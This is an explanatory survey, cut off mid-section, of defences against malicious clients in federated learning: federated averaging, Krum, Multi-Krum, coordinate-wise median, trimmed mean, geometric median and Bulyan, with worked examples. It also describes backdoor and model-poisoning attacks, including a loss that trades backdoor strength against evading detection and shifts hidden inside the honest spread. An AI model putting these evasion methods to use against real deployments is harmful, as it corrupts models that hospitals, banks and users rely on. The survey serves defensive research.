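# Defences against malicious clients in federated learning: robust aggregation, single-metric exclusion and multi-phase inspection

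## How federated learning works and what a malicious client can do

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate clients, such as phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the resulting change in the model's parameters to a central server. The server combines these changes, updates the shared model and sends it out again. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the name and the standard algorithm. Google has since used the method for next-word prediction in its Gboard keyboard, Apple for speech recognition in Siri and the Chinese bank WeBank for predicting credit risk, according to *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025).

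Federated learning keeps private data off the server, but the server therefore cannot check how a client produced the results it sends. Someone who controls a client can relabel its data, rewrite its training program or make up the result. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) also lists attackers who control the server or intercept messages. Work on malicious clients usually leaves out those attackers and assumes an honest server with little information beyond what the clients send.

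### One round of training

Training runs in rounds, and Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, divide a round into five steps. The server first selects clients; a phone might qualify only while it is idle, plugged in and on unmetered wi-fi. Next, the server sends the selected clients the current global model, G. Each client then trains that model on its own data. It works through the data in small batches b and after each batch moves the parameters w a little in the direction that reduces the error:

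w ← w − η∇ℓ(w; b)

Here ℓ is the loss, which measures how wrong the model's predictions are, ∇ℓ is its gradient, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the move. After one or more passes over its data, client k has a local model Lₖ and returns the client update Uₖ = Lₖ − G. The server combines the updates with an aggregation rule in the fourth step and adds the result to the global model in the fifth.

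In federated averaging, the algorithm of McMahan and colleagues, the aggregation rule is a weighted mean:

G′ = G + Σₖ (nₖ / n) · Uₖ

G′ is the new global model, nₖ is the number of training examples that client k holds, and n is the total across the clients in the round. The original formula averages the local models instead of the updates, which gives the same result because the weights add up to one.

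Long local training reduces communication, which is the scarce resource on phones. To reach 99% accuracy on handwritten digits with a small convolutional network, McMahan and colleagues needed 626 rounds when each client took a single step per round, and 18 when each made twenty passes over its data in batches of ten. They also found that averaging depends on a common starting point. Two digit models with different random starting points averaged into a bad model, while two with the same starting point averaged into one better than either. Federated averaging meets this condition because all clients begin each round from G. The common start also lets the server sensibly compare the updates of one round by length and direction, as many defences do.

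A malicious client can increase its weight nₖ / n by overstating the size of its dataset, because clients report their own dataset sizes and the server cannot verify them (*Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, 2021). If ten clients hold 600 examples each and one reports 5,400, its weight rises from a tenth to a half. Many defences therefore give every client the same weight, 1/n, where n is now the number of clients. Krauß and Dmitrienko (2023) do so explicitly in *Avoid Adversarial Adaption in Federated Learning by Multi-Metric Investigations*.

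Equal weighting gives a client with very little data as much weight as any other, without the client having to lie about how much data it has. Honest updates from small datasets are also noisier. According to *A Huber Loss Minimization Approach to Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (2023), the typical distance between an honest client's gradient and the true one is inversely proportional to the square root of the client's number of examples, so a client with a quarter of the data is typically about twice as far off. An outlying update from a small client is therefore weak evidence that the client is malicious.

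Updates can also reveal some of the client's training data. In a next-word model, certain parameters change only if the user typed a particular word, so anyone who inspects the update can tell which words the user typed recently. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, designed a form of secure aggregation to address this problem. Each pair of clients agrees on a random mask, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. The masks cancel in the sum, so the server learns only the total. The masks also hide malicious updates, which hinders any defence that has to inspect updates individually.

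### Two kinds of deployment

The damage one client can do depends heavily on the type of client. Clients are organisations such as hospitals or banks in cross-silo federated learning, and phones, watches and other consumer devices in cross-device federated learning. The typical figures below come mainly from Avent and colleagues.

| | Cross-silo | Cross-device |
|---|---|---|
| Clients in total | 2 to 100 | up to 10 billion |
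| Clients in one round | usually all of them | 50 to 5,000 |
| Participation by one client | most or all rounds | often a single round |
| Can the server address a particular client? | yes | no |

A cross-device model may need 500 to 10,000 rounds of training, and at least 5% of the devices in a round can be expected to drop out. *Scalability and Performance Evaluation of Federated Learning Frameworks* (2026) still gives the cross-silo range as two to a hundred clients. *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice* (2025) observes that the best-known production systems are cross-device.

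One hostile hospital among ten has a tenth of the weight in the average in every round, if the server weights clients equally. One hostile phone among thousands has almost no weight and may never take part again. But the server in a cross-silo system knows which client sent which update and can keep a record from round to round. Defences that judge a client by its history need that record, which mostly does not exist in a large phone deployment.

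### Honest clients that disagree

Each client's dataset reflects one user's habits or one hospital's patients, so the data is not independent and identically distributed (non-IID). It would be IID if someone pooled all the data, shuffled it and dealt it out to clients at random. Each client would then hold a fair sample of the whole and, in McMahan and colleagues' terms, the expected loss on one client's data would equal the loss on everyone's.

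Avent and colleagues list several ways clients' datasets can differ. The inputs may vary while the task stays the same, as with people's handwriting. Examples with the same label may look different, as when photographs of parked cars in winter show snow only in some places. The same input may have different correct labels, as when people would finish the same sentence differently. Some clients have far more data than others. The mix of labels may also vary from client to client, which is called label skew. Most experiments on non-IID data use label skew because it is easy to produce from an existing dataset. McMahan and colleagues sorted 60,000 images of digits by label, cut them into 200 pieces and gave each of 100 clients two pieces, so that most clients had only two of the ten digits. The same small network, again with twenty passes per round in batches of ten, then took 173 rounds to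 reach the 99% target, compared with 18 on shuffled data.

For defences, it matters whether all clients' data is skewed in the same way. Krauß and Dmitrienko point out that a common test set-up gives every client much the same uneven mix of labels. Honest updates then still resemble one another, and a poisoned one stands out. When the mix differs between clients, a case they call inter-client non-IID, one client may have no examples of a class that dominates another's data. Its update then points in an unusual direction even though it is honest. They consider this case the most realistic and also the hardest, which seems right, since honest updates from a children's hospital and a cancer centre would look like outliers beside each other.

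The mix of available clients can also change over time. Phones tend to be charging and idle at night, so certain longitudes are over-represented at any given hour, and what counts as a normal update may change during the day.

### What the attacker wants and what it can do

Untargeted poisoning aims to lower the global model's accuracy on all inputs. With a backdoor, the model behaves normally except when an input contains a trigger, which makes it give an output the attacker chose. The trigger can be a small patch of coloured pixels that makes the model label a green car as a bird. It can also be a naturally occurring feature, such as the car's green colour, in which case the model labels every green car as a bird and the attacker doesn't need to alter the input.

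Researchers disagree about whether backdoor attacks are more or less serious than other attacks. Khan and colleagues call them much weaker because they affect only a subset of inputs. Krauß and Dmitrienko think they pose the greater risk because they are harder to notice and can cause harm in applications such as self-driving cars. Much of the disagreement depends on whether one measures the number of wrong predictions or the harm a single one might do. Either way, backdoors are hard to notice, since tracking only overall accuracy will not reveal them to the server.

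An attacker can pursue either goal in two ways. In data poisoning, the attacker changes the client's training data, for instance by swapping labels or stamping triggers on images, and lets the normal training program run. In model poisoning, the attacker interferes with training itself or edits the update afterwards, perhaps multiplying it to give it more influence. Poisoned data produces an altered update, so Avent and colleagues treat data poisoning as a special case of poisoning the update, and a defence that withstood arbitrary updates would cover both. Data poisoning may still be the more common threat in practice, because many more clients may be able to alter their data than to directly control what they send.

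Much of the theory assumes the worst case, in which a malicious client can send the server anything. Such a client is called Byzantine, a term from distributed computing. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025) uses the usual version of this threat model, in which the attackers know the whole system and cooperate with one another. The server itself gives them some of this knowledge, because it sends the global model to every client it selects.

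An adaptive attacker knows the defence and shapes its updates to pass it. The standard technique is to train the malicious model on two objectives at once:

Loss = α · Loss(attack) + (1 − α) · Loss(evasion)

The attack term is small when the model does well on both ordinary and triggered inputs. The evasion term is small when the update is close to an honest one on whatever the defence measures, such as its length. The attacker can estimate honest values by first training an honest model on the client's clean data. A high α gives a strong backdoor that is easier to catch, while a low α gives an inconspicuous update that may achieve little. A good defence forces the attacker to give up as much backdoor strength as possible to avoid detection, and it fails if both terms can be small at once.

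Nearly all defences also need an honest majority, meaning that fewer than half of the clients in each round are malicious. Many experiments set the malicious share at 20%, but the share in a single round can be much higher because the server draws clients at random. If 20% of a large population is malicious and the server picks ten clients, five or more of them will be malicious in about one round in thirty, or some sixteen times in 500 rounds. With 50 clients per round, the chance that at least half are malicious falls below one in 50,000. If the server weights clients by dataset size, the malicious clients' share of the training examples must also be small.

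### One client against the average

In a simple example, a model has one parameter and ten equally weighted clients. Nine honest clients each send an update of 1, and the tenth, which is malicious, sends −99. The sum is 9 − 99 = −90, so the average is −9, and the global parameter falls by 9 instead of rising by 1.

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that a single malicious client can force any weighted average to take any value, provided its own weight is not zero. With ten equally weighted clients, the attacker sends ten times the value it wants, minus the sum of the other updates. If the other nine updates sum to 9, it sends −90 − 9 = −99 to make the average −9, or 50 − 9 = 41 to make it 5. The digit network of McMahan and colleagues had 1,663,370 parameters, and the same calculation works for each one. The attacker needs to know what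 the others sent to get the exact result, but a rough guess does nearly as much harm. Changing the weights does not help unless the server already knows whose weight to set to zero.

### Measuring an attack and responding to it

Main-task accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the global model gets right. Untargeted poisoning lowers it. Backdoors are measured by the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that receive the attacker's chosen output. Krauß and Dmitrienko call this backdoor accuracy and count an attack as successful above 60%. The baseline can be above zero. A clean model will score about 10% if the test puts triggers on images from ten equally common classes, including the target class.

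Defences that exclude clients also need to be measured by two error rates. The false-positive rate is the share of honest clients that the defence excludes, and the false-negative rate is the share of malicious clients that it keeps. If a round has 40 honest and 10 malicious clients, and the defence excludes four honest and eight malicious ones, the false-positive rate is 4 out of 40, or 10%, and the false-negative rate is 2 out of 10, or 20%. Whether these rates are acceptable depends on the attack, because a single poisoned update is sometimes enough to plant a backdoor. False positives do more harm when the data is non-IID, because the honest clients most likely to be excluded are those with unusual data, and the model then loses what it could have learned only from them.

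Krauß and Dmitrienko sort the possible responses into three groups, which the ten clients above can illustrate. The server can limit influence, for example by capping the length of every update. With a cap of 1, the −99 becomes −1 and the average is 0.8. The server can instead use robust aggregation, which replaces the mean with a rule that stays close to the honest average even when some updates are arbitrary. The middle value of the ten, for instance, is 1. Or it can use exclusion, also called filtering, and drop the −99 before averaging the rest, which again gives 1. Krauß and Dmitrienko, whose own defence uses exclusion, argue that the first two approaches inevitably reduce ordinary accuracy somewhat, while exclusion avoids this loss but can have high rates of false positives and false negatives.

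All three do well here because the honest clients agree perfectly and the attacker does not try to hide. If the honest updates had ranged from −2 to 4, a malicious client could have sent −2 in every round without looking more unusual than an honest one.

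## Replacing the average with a robust estimate, 2017 to 2018

Two older fields had each solved part of this problem. In distributed computing, the usual protection against Byzantine machines is replication, in which several machines perform the same calculation and the system accepts the majority result. Blanchard and colleagues explain why this doesn't work for machine learning. There would be little point in having many clients if they all repeated the same calculation on the same data, but when each client uses its own data, the server cannot check whether an update came from real training.

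The other field is robust statistics, pioneered by Peter Huber, which studies how to estimate a quantity when some of the data is corrupt. Its simplest tool is the median. If fewer than half of a set of numbers are corrupt, the median always lies between two honest values, however extreme the corrupt ones are. But a client update is a list of perhaps millions of numbers, and the median can be extended to such lists in several ways. A defence must also let the server learn. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) point out in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* that a server that always output zero would be immune to malicious clients but would learn nothing.

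Most of this early work analyses a simpler setting than federated averaging. Each client takes one step per round and returns its gradient, which equals the client update up to a constant factor. Below, n is the number of clients in a round, f the number of malicious ones and d the number of parameters. In the example used for most of the rules, four honest clients send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3, and a malicious one sends 10. The mean of the honest values is 1.075, but the mean of all five is 2.86.

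### Krum and Multi-Krum

Picking the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others works against one malicious client but not against two. If one sends 100 and the other sends 20.86, alongside the four honest updates, the mean of all six is also 20.86. The mean minimises the total squared distance, so the server picks the second malicious update. A safer method would search every group of n − f updates for the most tightly clustered one, but with 50 clients and f = 10 there are about ten billion groups.

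Blanchard and colleagues combined the two ideas in Krum, which they named after a Bulgarian khan who fought the Byzantine Empire. Krum scores each update only by its nearest neighbours:

s(i) = Σ ‖Uᵢ − Uⱼ‖², summed over the n − f − 2 updates Uⱼ closest to Uᵢ

The server then uses only the update with the lowest score. In the example, n = 5 and f = 1, so each score covers two neighbours.

| Update | Two nearest others | Score |
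|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.0 and 1.1 | 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 |
| 1.0 | 0.9 and 1.1 | 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 |
| 1.1 | 1.0 and 0.9 (or 1.3) | 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 |
| 1.3 | 1.1 and 1.0 | 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13 |
| 10 | 1.3 and 1.1 | 75.69 + 79.21 = 154.90 |

Krum selects 1.0. The proof depends on the number of neighbours. An honest update has f + 1 updates outside its neighbourhood, so at least one of those is honest, and no malicious neighbour is further away than that one. Malicious clients therefore cannot raise an honest client's score by much. Krum can still select a malicious update, but only if its score is at least as low as every honest one. If n is at least 2f + 3, the malicious update's neighbours include at least one honest update, so it can only score that low by lying fairly close to the honest ones.

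In *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017), the conference version of their paper, Blanchard and colleagues argue that Krum was the first provably Byzantine-resilient algorithm for this kind of training. What they prove is that the output points, on average, within 90 degrees of the true gradient g, provided that honest gradients are independent samples from one distribution and that

η · √d · σ < ‖g‖, where η² = 2 · [n − f + (f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1)) / (n − 2f − 2)]

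Here √d · σ is the typical distance between one honest gradient and the true one. With 50 clients and f = 10, η is about 20, so the true gradient must be about 20 times as long as a single client's typical error. This condition is hard to meet because larger batches reduce the error only with the square root of the batch size, and the true gradient shrinks towards zero as training approaches an optimum. The theorem therefore guarantees only that the model reaches a region where the gradient is small compared with the noise. Inside that region, malicious clients can exploit the noise to bias the server's choice.

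The server's computation grows as n²(d + log n), mostly because it compares every pair of updates. For 50 clients and the 1,663,370-parameter digit network, it compares 1,225 pairs and calculates about two billion squared differences per round, which is manageable. With 5,000 phones, it would compare about 12.5 million pairs.

Krum also discards nearly all the honest updates, because it uses only one of the n updates. Multi-Krum instead averages the m updates with the lowest scores. In the example, m = 3 gives 1.0, while m = 4 averages exactly the honest clients' updates and gives 1.075. Blanchard and colleagues originally analysed a slower variant that reruns Krum after removing each selected update. They left open whether the faster version, which computes the scores once, had the same guarantee.

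Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2019), in *AGGREGATHOR*, answered that question with a proof for any m up to n − f − 2. Seven years later Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, presented their own result as the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust. It is not the first, but it does cover larger values of m, up to n − f, and it measures something more useful. Their robustness coefficient κ* is the largest possible value of

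‖output − honest mean‖² / (average squared distance of honest updates from the honest mean)

over all possible updates and all possible sets of n − f honest clients. For 50 clients and f = 10, their bounds put Krum between 1.5 and 7.8 and Multi-Krum with m = 40 between 1.3 and 4.4. The earlier upper bound for Krum, from *Fixing by Mixing* (2023), comes to 8. No rule can do better than f / (n − 2f), which is 0.33 here. A coefficient of 4.4 means that the output could be off by about twice the typical spread of the honest updates, so the guarantee weakens as honest clients disagree more. (The two later papers count one more neighbour in each score than the original did. In the five-client example this small change would make Krum select 1.1.)

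Experiments also generally favour Multi-Krum, and Bareilles and colleagues cite several in which it beats Krum on both robustness and training speed. But to choose m well, the server has to know f, the number of malicious clients. A NeurIPS reviewer of the original paper objected to its experiments on this point, asking how anyone would know the number of adversaries when setting m = n − f. In the federated learning library Flower, the operator still has to enter this number (*Source code for flwr.serverapp.strategy.multikrum*).

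### The median and the trimmed mean

Yin and colleagues instead treated each parameter separately. The coordinate-wise median sorts the n values that the clients sent for a parameter and takes the middle one. The coordinate-wise trimmed mean removes a fraction β of the values at each end and averages the rest. In the example, the median is 1.1. With β = 0.2, the trimmed mean drops 0.9 and 10 and gives (1.0 + 1.1 + 1.3) / 3 = 1.13. The result need not match any client's update, because the values for different parameters can come from different clients. Sorting takes little computation. Its running time grows as d · n · log n, and it does not require comparing pairs of updates.

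Their guarantees show what each rule costs in accuracy. Suppose that each client holds N examples, all drawn from the same distribution. Leaving out constants, logarithms and the effect of d, the error in the learned parameters is at most

- trimmed mean: (f/n) / √N + 1 / √(nN)
- median: (f/n) / √N + 1 / √(nN) + 1/N

The term 1 / √(nN) is the ordinary error from limited data, and (f/n) / √N is the error that malicious clients can add. Yin and colleagues proved that no algorithm can avoid either one. The median has an extra 1/N term because the median of a lopsided distribution differs from its mean. With 100 clients, 10 of them malicious, and 100 examples each, all three terms equal 0.01. With 10 examples each, the first two rise to about 0.03 and the third to 0.1, so the median is a poor choice when clients hold very little data.

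The trimmed mean requires β to be at least f/n, so the server needs an upper bound on the malicious share, and setting it too high discards honest values. It also requires extreme gradients to be very rare. The median needs only bounded variance and skewness, and it doesn't require a value for f. Both rules require an honest majority.

To test the two rules, Yin and colleagues split the MNIST images of handwritten digits among 40 machines and made 5% of them malicious. The malicious machines replaced each label y with 9 − y, then computed their gradients normally, so the values they sent weren't extreme. With averaging, a simple linear classifier reached 88.0% accuracy without the attack and 76.8% with it. Under attack, the median reached 87.2% and the trimmed mean 86.9%. Both rules recovered most of the lost accuracy, but the test used a weak attack by two machines, a small model and evenly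 shuffled data.

The theory fits large models badly. The median's guarantee holds only if n is more than about four times d, which for the digit network would take millions of clients in every round. The trimmed mean has no such condition, but its error bound grows in proportion to d. Some of this loss is unavoidable with these two rules. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) assumes only that the variance is limited in every direction, and finds that the worst-case error of both rules is √d times that of the best possible estimator, or about 1,290 times for the digit network. More elaborate estimators avoid this factor, but the median and trimmed mean remain popular because they are simple and fast. *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) justifies using them on the same grounds.

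### The geometric median

The geometric median treats each update as a single point and finds the z that minimises the total distance to all of them:

z = argmin Σᵢ ‖z − Uᵢ‖

Squaring the distances would give the mean. Without squaring, a distant point has no more pull on the result than a near one, so an attacker gains little by sending a very large update. For single numbers, this method gives the ordinary median, which is again 1.1 in the example.

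Chen, Su and Xu (2017), in *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*, applied the geometric median to batch averages instead of individual updates. The server divides the clients into k equal batches, averages the gradients within each and takes the geometric median of the k averages. Averaging first reduces the noise, but one malicious client can spoil a whole batch, so k has to be somewhat larger than 2f, where f is the number of malicious clients. With 60 clients and f = 5, the server could form 12 batches of five, of which at least seven would be clean. The method is the same as the plain mean when k = 1 and the same as the ordinary geometric median when each batch has one client.

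The guarantee rests on a simple property. If a fraction a of the points is bad, a < 1/2, and all the others lie within a distance r of the true value, the geometric median lies within

r · 2(1 − a) / (1 − 2a)

of it. That is 2.7r when 20% of the points are bad, 6r at 40% and 11r at 45%, so the protection fades well before the attackers reach half. Chen and colleagues proved that the error in the final model is at most about √f times what it would be without attackers, even if different clients are malicious in different rounds. Their proof assumes that all data comes from one distribution, that the loss is strongly convex (shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, which is not true of neural networks) and that the server knows f. They suggest estimating f from records of past system failures. That may work for broken machines, but past failures are little guide to how many clients an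 attacker will control. The server's work per round grows roughly as nd plus a term in f · d.

Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019), in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, adapted the geometric median to training with many local steps, and to secure aggregation. Krum and the coordinate-wise rules need to see individual updates, which secure aggregation hides. The geometric median can instead be approximated by repeated weighted averaging:

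v ← Σ βᵢUᵢ / Σ βᵢ, where βᵢ = 1 / max(ε, ‖v − Uᵢ‖)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The server sends its current estimate v to the clients, each client computes its own weight βᵢ, and secure aggregation reveals only the two sums. Starting from the mean of 2.86, three repetitions on the example give 1.61, 1.25 and 1.22. By then most of the malicious client's influence is gone, but the estimate is still 0.12 above 1.1. *FedSECA* (2024) also uses three repetitions when it tests this method. According to Pillutla and colleagues, the method needs three times as much communication as federated averaging.

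The method of Pillutla and colleagues needs no estimate of f and tolerates malicious clients with up to half of the total weight. But it assumes that a malicious client that sends a poisoned update still follows the averaging protocol honestly, including when it calculates its own weight. They note that no rule built from secure averages can withstand clients that cheat at that stage. This is a serious assumption, because an attacker who controls a phone's training program might well control this step too. The convergence proof covers only least-squares models trained on identically distributed data.

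### High dimension and Bulyan

Krum and the geometric median both rely on an update's overall distance from the others, which in high dimension is a poor measure of the difference in any single parameter. Damaskinos and colleagues illustrate the problem with the diagonals of shapes whose sides have length 1. The diagonal is √2 for a square, √3 for a cube and √d for a cube in d dimensions. Small differences in many parameters therefore add up to a large distance, and an attacker can concentrate that whole distance in a single parameter.

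Suppose a model has a million parameters, and each honest update typically differs from the honest mean by 0.001 in every parameter. Each honest update is then at a distance of √1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1 from the mean, and the squared distance between two honest updates is about 2. A malicious client sends the honest mean with one parameter shifted by 0.9. The squared distance from this update to an honest one is about 1 + 0.81 = 1.81, so Krum selects it over any honest update, even though one parameter is off by 900 times the normal amount. The attacker has to know the honest mean fairly well, but these papers generally assume that it does.

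*The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (El Mhamdi et al., 2018) showed that this leeway grows at least as fast as √d and that an attacker can use it to steer training towards a useless model. The earlier guarantees still hold then, because they ensure only that training settles at a point where the loss is flat. A neural network's loss has many such points, and the model is inaccurate at some of them.

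Their remedy, Bulyan, filters whole updates first and then individual parameters:

1. Run Krum, or another rule of that kind, and move the selected update to a separate set. Repeat until the set holds n − 2f updates.
2. For each parameter, find the median of the selected values and average the n − 4f values closest to it.

The first step removes updates that are far away overall, while the second catches an extreme value hidden among ordinary ones within an update. In the million-parameter example, Krum would still select the malicious update, but its shifted value would be far from the median and so be left out of the average. Bulyan needs n ≥ 4f + 3, so that at least 2f + 3 updates enter the second step and no more than f of them are malicious. Even one malicious client therefore requires seven clients in total, so the five-client example is too small for Bulyan.

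In return, Bulyan keeps every parameter of the output within a distance on the order of 1/√d of an honest client's value. Damaskinos and colleagues call this strong resilience, and describe Krum and Multi-Krum as weakly resilient. The computation time still grows as n²d, because the server can compute the distances once and reuse them. In their tests without any attack, Multi-Krum slowed training by 19% compared with ordinary TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software, and Bulyan slowed it by 43%. They also found that ordinary software problems can defeat a robust rule. TensorFlow by default let any machine in the cluster overwrite the shared parameters directly, which would have made the aggregation rule irrelevant. A malicious client can also send infinities or values that are not numbers, which the server's code has to handle.

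Bulyan discards most of the values it receives for each parameter. With 50 clients and f = 10, its first step keeps 30 updates and its second averages only ten values, even though 40 of the clients are honest.

### Known f, similar data and the clients left out

The limits below come from applying each rule's conditions to a round with 50 clients. A rule's guarantee can be very loose near its limit, as the figures for the geometric median showed.

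| Rule | Malicious clients tolerated out of 50 | Must the server know f? | Server's work grows roughly as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum and Multi-Krum | 23 | yes | n²d |
| Coordinate-wise median | 24 | no | nd log n |
| Trimmed mean | 24 | an upper limit | nd log n |
| Geometric median | 24 | no | nd per repetition |
| Bulyan | 11 | yes | n²d |

Underestimating f can undo the protection. If the client that sent 1.3 in the example also turns malicious and sends 10, a trimmed mean that removes one value at each end returns (1.0 + 1.1 + 10) / 3 = 4.03, which is worse than the plain mean with one attacker. Even if the overall malicious share is estimated correctly, the number of malicious clients varies between rounds and can exceed what the rule tolerates. With ten clients per round from a population that is 20% malicious, Krum can tolerate three malicious clients and Bulyan one. The number of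 malicious clients exceeds Krum's limit in about 12% of rounds and Bulyan's in about 62%. Including more clients in each round reduces this risk, but comparing every pair then takes a lot of computation.

The other shared assumption is that honest clients have similar data. *A Little Is Enough* (2019), whose attack exploits the spread among honest updates, notes that all the defences of the time assumed independent and identically distributed updates. Under that assumption, discarding honest updates does little harm beyond adding some noise, because the outlier is a different client each time and the discarded updates are spread roughly evenly across clients over many rounds.

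With non-IID data, the same clients are outliers in every round. Bareilles and colleagues derive their lower bound for Krum from an arrangement of two groups, which also shows what happens to a minority. Suppose that the clients are ten honest hospitals and that one parameter matters to only four of them, perhaps because it helps to recognise a disease that the other six never see. The four send 1 for this parameter and the six send 0. The mean is 0.4, so a model trained with federated averaging would gradually learn to recognise the disease. If the server sets f = 2, the trimmed mean returns 0.33, but Krum, the median and the geometric median all return 0, as does Multi-Krum with m = 6, the largest value that the 2019 proof allows. With any of the rules that return 0, the model never learns to recognise the disease, though overall accuracy may hardly change because the other six hospitals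 lose nothing. Raising m to 8 includes two of the four hospitals and gives 0.25, but it would also include two malicious clients that sent 1.

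## Small coordinated deviations and the repairs they prompted, 2019 to 2026

The guarantees for Krum, the median and the other early rules limit how far malicious clients can move the result of a single round, but not the damage from small errors in the same direction every round.

Suppose a model has one parameter x and the honest gradient is μx, so the loss is lowest at x = 0 and μ is its curvature. If malicious clients shift the aggregate by a constant b, training settles where the honest gradient balances the shift, at x = b/μ. The loss there is b²/(2μ) above its minimum. With b = 0.1, the parameter ends up off by 1 if μ = 0.1 and by 10 if μ = 0.01. Random noise of the same size does much less harm when the training steps are small, because it changes direction from round to round and mostly cancels out.

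### Shifts that hide in the honest spread

*A Little Is Enough* showed that a malicious client can do harm by sending values close to the honest ones. Earlier attacks and defences were built on the assumption that only values far from the honest ones could do harm. Honest updates differ from one another even when all the data comes from one distribution, because each client trains on its own random sample, so a malicious value within that spread does not stand out.

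The paper's example has 50 clients, 24 of them malicious, and a server that takes the median. A majority is 26, so the attackers need two honest clients whose values are even higher than theirs. Two out of 50 is 4%, and 4% of a normal distribution lies more than 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, so the example sets the largest shift the attackers can hide at 1.75 standard deviations. This is slightly too high, because the two should be counted out of the 26 honest clients, which gives about 1.43. The difference hardly matters in practice, because 24 high values push the median to the upper end of the honest ones in either case. If all clients draw from one distribution, the attackers don't need to see anyone else's data, because their own clean updates are a fair sample of everyone's.

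Distance-based rules fail for the same reason as in the million-parameter example. The honest mean is closer to the honest updates than they are to each other. An attacker can therefore shift every parameter of that mean by one standard deviation, instead of shifting a single parameter a long way, and still be about as close to the honest updates as they are to each other. Identical malicious updates are also at distance zero from one another, which lowers their Krum scores further.

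The experiments used 51 clients and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, on which the small network reached 59.6% accuracy without an attack. With 20% of clients malicious and a shift of one standard deviation, plain averaging lost 28% of that accuracy, the trimmed mean 45%, Bulyan 52% and Krum 66%, which left Krum at about 20%. Averaging did best because it dilutes the shift. If 24% of clients shift by 1.5 standard deviations, the average moves by 0.36 standard deviations. Bulyan's first step can increase the malicious share of updates. With 12 malicious clients out of 51, it keeps 27 updates, and if those include all 12 malicious ones, the malicious share rises from 24% to 44%.

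Backdoors required even smaller shifts. At no more than 0.2 standard deviations, the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 was 81% against the trimmed mean, 84% against Bulyan and 95% against Krum, while ordinary accuracy fell by four to eight points. The success rate against plain averaging was 7%, no better than chance. Averaging is still unsafe, because a larger shift gave a 100% success rate against it on handwritten digits, and a single client can overwrite the average completely.

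### Attacks fitted to a known rule

In *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019) studied how much harm an attacker could do if it knew the server's aggregation rule. Their attack searches for updates that the rule will accept and that push the global model away from the direction it would otherwise have taken. They tested it with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, on moderately non-IID data, and told the server exactly how many clients were malicious. The table shows the share of test images that a neural network misclassified when the attacker also knew the honest updates.

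| Rule | Digits, no attack | Digits, attacked | Tissue images, no attack | Tissue images, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 11% | 77% | 29% | 81% |
| Trimmed mean | 6% | 23% | 17% | 69% |
| Median | 6% | 32% | 17% | 63% |

Attackers who knew only their own clients' data did nearly as well in most cases, reaching 75% against Krum and 28% against the median on digits. Random updates had almost no effect on digits.

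The mathematical guarantees still held in these experiments. Fang and colleagues explain that such guarantees describe how the error grows and leave out constant factors, so bounds of 1/√N and 100/√N count as the same. A bound of the best possible order can therefore still allow a large error in practice, contrary to what had been assumed. The server could not have detected the attack by watching the training error, which kept falling. However, the attack did depend on knowing the aggregation rule. With a simpler classifier, the version fitted to the trimmed mean left Krum's error at 14%, though it raised the median's from 13% to 20%.

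In 2021 Shejwalkar and Houmansadr largely removed that dependence in *Manipulating the Byzantine*. They compared attackers who knew the aggregation rule, the honest updates, both or neither. The table gives their results for CIFAR-10 with a larger network and 50 clients, 20% of them malicious. The last column shows the better of two attacks that use neither kind of knowledge.

| Rule | Accuracy without attack | Points lost to the attack of Fang and colleagues | Points lost to the new attack, rule and updates known | Points lost to the new attack, neither known |
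|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 53.5% | 21.8 | 43.6 | 30.2 |
| Multi-Krum | 67.6% | 12.6 | 36.8 | 31.7 |
| Bulyan | 66.9% | 12.3 | 45.6 | 41.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 67.7% | 15.8 | 45.8 | 38.7 |
| Median | 65.5% | 12.9 | 40.9 | 39.5 |

Hiding the aggregation rule from the attacker helped the server by less than eight points, except when the rule was Krum. These attacks keep the malicious update about as close to the honest updates as those are to each other. This disproves the assumption that an update is safe to average if it falls among the honest ones.

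The older attack looks weak here partly because the clients' data is IID. Attacks did more damage on more realistic data. With images of handwriting from 3,400 different writers, Multi-Krum's accuracy fell from 86.6% to about 7% against an attacker with neither kind of knowledge. When only ten of the 50 CIFAR-10 clients, chosen at random, took part in each round, the trimmed mean lost 14.0 points instead of 45.8, because many rounds then contained few malicious clients.

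Shejwalkar and Houmansadr found that their poisoned models converged to poor solutions, and concluded that "convergence is not enough". Both attacks have since become standard tests, and Khan and colleagues still relied on them in 2025.

### Client momentum and centred clipping

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, traced the problem of accumulating shifts to the fact that the early rules forget everything between rounds. They proved that any method whose result would stay the same if the clients swapped identities in each round keeps an error in the loss of at least the order of

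δσ² / μ

however long training continues. Here δ is the malicious share and σ² is the noise, the average squared distance between a client's gradient in one round and its true gradient. The simple model above gives the same expression. A share δ of clients can pass for the rare extreme values of a noisy distribution and thereby move the average by about √δ · σ. Putting b = √δ · σ into b²/(2μ) gives δσ²/(2μ).

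Their remedy is client momentum:

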